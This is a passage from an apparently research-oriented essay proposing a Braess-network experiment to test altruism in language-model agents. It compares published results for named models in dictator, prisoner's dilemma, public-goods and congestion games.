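Experimenters need to shuffle the route names in a Braess prompt, their order, and the route used in the worked example. They can also change the story from commuters to data packets or plain numbered options. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) does this outside routing, placing the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game in different moral contexts and varying the opponents' behaviour. Some stories also change how much harm a delay does. Ten points of delay are worse for ambulances than for commuters, and a considerate agent should respond to the difference. Such a story should be grouped with the changes in benefit, not the changes of name.

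### A protocol for the 18-player Braess network

The following protocol is a proposal that combines these methods. Nobody appears to have run it as a whole, and language-model experiments have covered its parts unevenly:

- **Own-cost goal:** tried in the Braess network by Goodyear and colleagues.
- **Total-cost goal:** apparently untried in routing games, though generous and altruistic roles have been tried in other games.
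- **Known social weight:** tried by Mumcu and Yilmaz with a shared resource, but not in a road network.
- **One agent in scripted traffic:** tried in routing with a learning vehicle but apparently not with a language model. Affonso's models did play the prisoner's dilemma against fixed programs.
- **Separate changes in cost and benefit:** apparently untried in routing. The empty vehicles are new.
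- **Changed names and wording:** tried on two identical roads by Ezaki and colleagues.

The three goals in the table are to minimise one's own cost, to minimise the total cost to everyone, and none.

| Stage | Conditions | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding | Agents calculate the cost of each route to themselves and to the others | 50 traffic patterns in each of 10 wordings |
| 2. One agent, scripted traffic | 3 goals, with the 4 costs and 4 passenger numbers above | 200 single choices per combination: 20 in each of 10 wordings |
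| 3. Known weights | A formula chooses for all 18 agents, with $w$ = 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1 | 10 groups per weight, 40 rounds each |
| 4. Free groups of 18 | 3 goals and 2 records of past rounds | 20 groups per combination, 40 rounds each |

In stage 4, one record summarizes payoffs and everyone's choices. The other also shows how each route would have affected the agent's own payoff and the others' payoffs, to draw attention to both. Groups without a goal can also play with results hidden until the end, to rule out cooperation for the sake of later rounds.

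The four stages need about 125,000 calls to the model, close to the 118,000 decisions in Ezaki and colleagues' main experiment. Most of the calls are for the groups, because the 720 choices in one group affect one another and count as a single observation. Runs in different conditions should use the same names and wording so that the experimenter can compare them in pairs. If 15 of 20 pairs differed in the same direction, the result would be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided sign test.

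The experimenter should save the full prompt and reply, the model version and the settings for every call. In groups, each agent should state how many drivers it expects on each link before it chooses a route. The record of each round should include every agent's route, the number of drivers on every link and the total cost. Ezaki and colleagues repeated three runs after four weeks to see whether the model had changed, and found only small differences. They also fixed their main predictions, tests and cut-offs before the main runs, which is particularly important here because so many results could be described as partly altruistic.

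Stage 2 determines whether results from the later stages can be used to infer motives. It is reasonable to require that agents with the own-cost goal stay on the bridge route in at least 95 per cent of choices, and that agents with the total-cost goal minimise the total cost to themselves and the passengers in at least 90 per cent. To do so, the total-cost agents must leave the bridge route when the weight in the table of costs and passengers is below 1 and stay when it is above 1, so an agent that always leaves would fail.

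| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Agents with the own-cost goal often leave the bridge route | The test measures skill, and other scores are unreliable |
| Agents with the total-cost goal choose well in scripted traffic but score low in groups | The group score measures coordination |
| Groups with a known weight swing, or the calculated weight is wrong | The group score cannot recover a motive |
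| Agents without a goal leave equally often for empty vehicles and for passengers | Against altruism |
| They leave more often for more passengers and less often at a higher cost to themselves, in nearly all wordings | For altruism, with $w$ given by the ratio of the two effects |
| They do so under only one story or set of names | Against a general concern for others |
| They leave in scripted traffic but not in groups | For altruism, but wrong forecasts or the others' selfishness may suppress it |
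| They stay even when 10 points of their own would save 17 passengers 170 | Against altruism above a weight of 0.06, if agents with the total-cost goal passed |

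## Agreement with other tests of altruism

If a model leaves the bridge route because it cares about other drivers, it should also give something up for others in games without roads. Researchers have tested many language models in three such games: the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. The results are less consistent than they would be if each model had a single level of altruism.

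### What each game isolates

The dictator game involves no strategy, because the recipient makes no choice for the agent to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice may depend on what it believes about one partner. In the public-goods game, a group shares the benefit of a contribution. A Braess network has many more players, and both the agent's sacrifice and the others' gain change with traffic.

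The games also require different amounts of altruism. The first three rows below use the payoffs from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025).

| Game | Cost to the agent | Total gain to others | Altruism weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, per point given | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Public-goods game, four players | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
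| Braess network, other 17 on the bridge route | 30 | 170 | 0.18 |

An agent with a weight of 0.25 would leave the bridge route but keep everything in the other three games. Different choices in different games can therefore come from one stable preference.

In the dictator game, an agent with a fixed altruism weight would give everything or nothing, but models often give about half, which suggests that they prefer equal shares. In a routing game, that preference can work against restraint. Agents who all take the bridge route pay the same amount, but if one leaves, it pays 390 while the others pay 350, so an agent that prefers equality has a reason to stay.

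### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models. One model in each pair answers directly, and the other reasons at length first. Each model played each game 100 times, with a prompt that named no goal.

| Model | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
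| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model was less generous in every pair and every game, although the difference was small for Claude outside the dictator game. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before the public-goods game. Its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent with one step to 33 per cent with 15. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring self-interest, a goal the game's prompt did not mention. At least in that trial, the extra steps changed the model's goal as well as the amount of reasoning.

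Reasoning may reduce mistakes more than it reduces concern for others. From GPT-4o to o1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 79 percentage points, but giving in the dictator game fell by less than 8. An agent needs no calculation to see that keeping all the money earns it the most, but it has to compare payoffs to see that defecting always earns more. Models that answer directly may therefore sometimes cooperate without having worked out the payoffs.

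A preference for equal shares is another possible explanation. In the dictator game the partner starts with nothing, but in the prisoner's dilemma both players start with 100 points, so there is no inequality to correct. This would fit the results for DeepSeek-V3, which gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game is 0.99. The dictator game's correlations with these two games are only 0.35 and 0.46, and with eight models neither is statistically significant. The 0.99 correlation may be partly due to wording, because "Option A" was the cooperative choice in both games. But a preference for that label can't fully explain the result, since DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoided Option A in these two games but chose it at least 90 per cent of the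 time in two other games where it meant punishing someone.

Cooperation also depended on the other players. In ten-round public-goods games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more.

### Cooperation without altruism

*CoopEval* tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price earns more. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points.

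In single rounds, the five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, almost always defected. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off and a small Qwen model also defected, so selfish play does not require long reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, where it contributed only about 20 per cent of the time. It had contributed in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's trials, but their prompt included neither a selfish goal nor a request for step-by-step reasoning.

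The researchers then changed the rules to make cooperation advantageous. The figures show how far average payoffs rose from the level where everyone defects towards the level where everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Payoff gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
| New partners each round, with full records of past play | 23% |
| New partners each round, with shorter records | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
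| A mediator that can choose on the players' behalf | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Under these rules, the models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating. The same models cooperated rarely in some cases and often in others, even though their instructed goal did not change, so a cooperation rate alone is a poor measure of altruism.

*CoopEval* may also help explain the Braess results, which came from a later version of GPT-4o. In some *CoopEval* cases, GPT-4o recognised that one action was always best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". If the later version did the same in the Braess game, some agents would have left the bridge route without intending to help anyone.

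### Altruism or equal shares?

The best evidence for a disposition shared between games comes from a model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues, who pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards generosity or selfishness, began with the 2,048 features (recurring patterns in that activity) that differed most between a generous and a selfish role in the dictator game.

The researchers then gave the model the generous role but replaced some features with their values from the selfish role. Replacing the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing features linked to quicker, associative tasks lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.6. At least in this model, features associated with reasoning played a large part in generosity, so reasoning and generosity need not conflict.

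The intervention was derived only from the dictator game, but it changed choices in the trust game and raised contributions in a public-goods game. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers manipulated a cause and saw the effect in several games.

But the same push raised the lowest offer that the model would accept in an ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Someone who wants equal shares has a reason to reject a low offer, but an altruist does not, since rejection hurts both players. The push may therefore have strengthened a norm of fairness. Some of the features promote words such as "split" and "equal", which fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues did not test the push in a congestion game, so its effect on road choices is unknown.

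### A city of 225 agents

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) uses a game closer to routing. Its 225 agents choose among nine city blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's utility is $2\rho$ when the share $\rho$ of places taken in its block is at most one half, and $1.5-\rho$ above that. Every agent gets the maximum utility of 1 when each block holds 25 agents.

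The prompt gives formulas for the agent's own reward and the collective reward. In the main experiment, it also includes an instruction to consider both when reasoning. In the table, a move is altruistic if it raised the group's total without raising the mover's own reward, and egoistic if it lowered the total without lowering the mover's own reward.

| Model | Group total, as a share of the optimum | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves | Group total with a message board |
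|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 85.6% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 93.4% |
| o3-mini | 85.6% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 51.9% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists", because the message board made some of them more considerate, and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers". "Altruistic Optimizer" is a poor label for Qwen2.5-7B. Without the board, it made no egoistic moves, but a third of its moves hurt both itself and the group, which looks more like confusion than altruism.

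Group totals are weak evidence of motives. Selfish agents could also reach 100 per cent, because the even split is a Nash equilibrium in which an agent that moves to another block drops from 1 to 0.98. The poor outcomes can be stable even among altruists. With the message board, o3-mini's published total and population inequality exactly match six blocks of 32 agents, one of 33 and two empty ones. An agent that left a block of 32 for an empty one would lose 0.82, while its 31 former neighbours would gain 0.62 between them, so even a full altruist would stay. The group could improve only if several agents moved together.

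Individual moves are better evidence. One DeepSeek-R1 agent made a move that left it 0.02 worse off and the others 1.42 better off. One o1-mini agent did the reverse, gaining 0.02 and leaving the others 1.46 worse off. Both decisions depend on whether the agent's altruism weight is above about 0.014, so a clear difference in behaviour may reflect a very small difference in concern for others.

This could explain why DeepSeek-R1 made this move even though it never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public-goods game. A weight between 0.014 and 0.33 fits both results, but not the 27.6 per cent that the model gave away as dictator, which again suggests something like fairness. The prompts also differed, since only the migration prompt mentioned a collective reward.

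Li and colleagues argue that the two types are stable because they persisted when the prompt changed. But a prompt that encouraged o1-mini to think about how others would react raised its group total from 85.6 to 93.6 per cent without any altruistic moves. Better foresight alone may explain that increase.

### The same models in more than one game

No published study appears to have given the same language models a routing game and one of the standard tests of altruism. Several have come close with other games in which crowding matters.

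Affonso had 25 models play 20 rounds of El Farol, as well as the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and public-goods games. In his main results, Affonso reports neither a separate El Farol score nor its correlation with the other games, but the full data are public, so other researchers could calculate the correlation. Even then, risk aversion would make El Farol a weak test of altruism. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) also includes El Farol and a public-goods game, but it measures how well models play rather than how altruistic they are.

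*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) pairs a public-goods game with a more promising game in which four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared resource. Each token is worth less as the group takes more. Selfish players who understood the payoffs would take about 18 each, but the group does best when each player takes 11 or 12. A player who takes 15 and expects the others to do the same has an implied altruism weight of about 0.38.

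Abels and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave three models 15 simple choice tasks, including ways of dividing money, and three games with a scripted partner. In one game, the return on using a shared resource falls with crowding. Preferences estimated from the simple tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but a behavioural model fitted to an agent's choices in one game did help predict its choices in the others. Most agents had instructions about what to value, such as their own payoff or equality, and kept the same instructions in every game, so some of the agreement between games may come from the instructions.

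Comparing results for the same model across separate studies gives a mixed picture.

| Model | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or public-goods game | Made many altruistic moves in the migration game |
| o1-mini | Contributed less and less in a public-goods game | Made almost no altruistic moves in the migration game |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Contributed more and more in a public-goods game | Cooperated in 14% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected |
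| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nearly always defected in single rounds | Cooperated about 70% of the time in repeated games |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Made no egoistic moves in the migration game | Was one of the larger models that often overloaded a shared resource |

Only o1-mini behaves similarly in both columns. The columns differ in prompts, opponents and number of rounds as well as in the games, so the differences in the other rows do not prove that preferences changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to maximise its own points in the single rounds, and repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

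### Stable preferences or separate habits?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the source of the public-goods results for o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B above, argues that models have stable tendencies. The two models largely kept their patterns when the researchers changed the size of the benefit, the starting money and the rules for punishment. However, these were all variations on one game, so the consistency could also come from a habit specific to that game.

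Affonso's results also show agreement across different games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and willingness to trust followed a similar pattern. Which company trained a model was a better predictor of both than the model's size. Li and Shirado cite research in which individual people behaved consistently across cooperation games, so it is plausible that a single trait also affects a model's behaviour across games.

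Models that cooperated more in Affonso's games did not demand less in bargaining. Cooperation also varied between versions, falling from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Any stable preference would therefore be specific to one version of a model, and researchers would have to measure it again after each update.

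So far, the evidence for a tendency that carries over between similar games is stronger than the evidence for a general altruism weight. In particular, a model's giving in a dictator game poorly predicts its choices in a congestion game.

#### Correlations that would settle it

A proper test would give many models both a dictator game and the Braess network with scripted traffic, using neutral prompts. The experimenter would vary how much each point given is worth to the recipient in the dictator game and how many passengers benefit in the Braess network. If the models that responded most to the recipient's gain also responded most to the passengers' gain, that would support a common trait. The correlation should remain after controlling for how well each model understands the costs, and it should also appear among models from the same company.

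A correlation near zero would count against a common trait only if each test gave consistent results on its own. Random error weakens correlations according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the correlations of each test with a reworded version of itself. If both are 0.5, two tests of exactly the same trait will correlate at only about 0.5. With 25 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are not fully independent.

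The experimenter could also change the scripted traffic to distinguish altruism from a preference for equal shares. If the other 17 agents all take the bridge route, an agent with an altruism weight of 0.5 leaves it, while one that cares mainly about equality stays. If the agents are instead split nine and nine over the outer routes, the agent with a weight of 0.5 switches to the bridge route to reduce its travel cost by 110. The agent that cares mainly about equality does not switch, because its cost would then be 190 while the others' costs would be 300 or 310.
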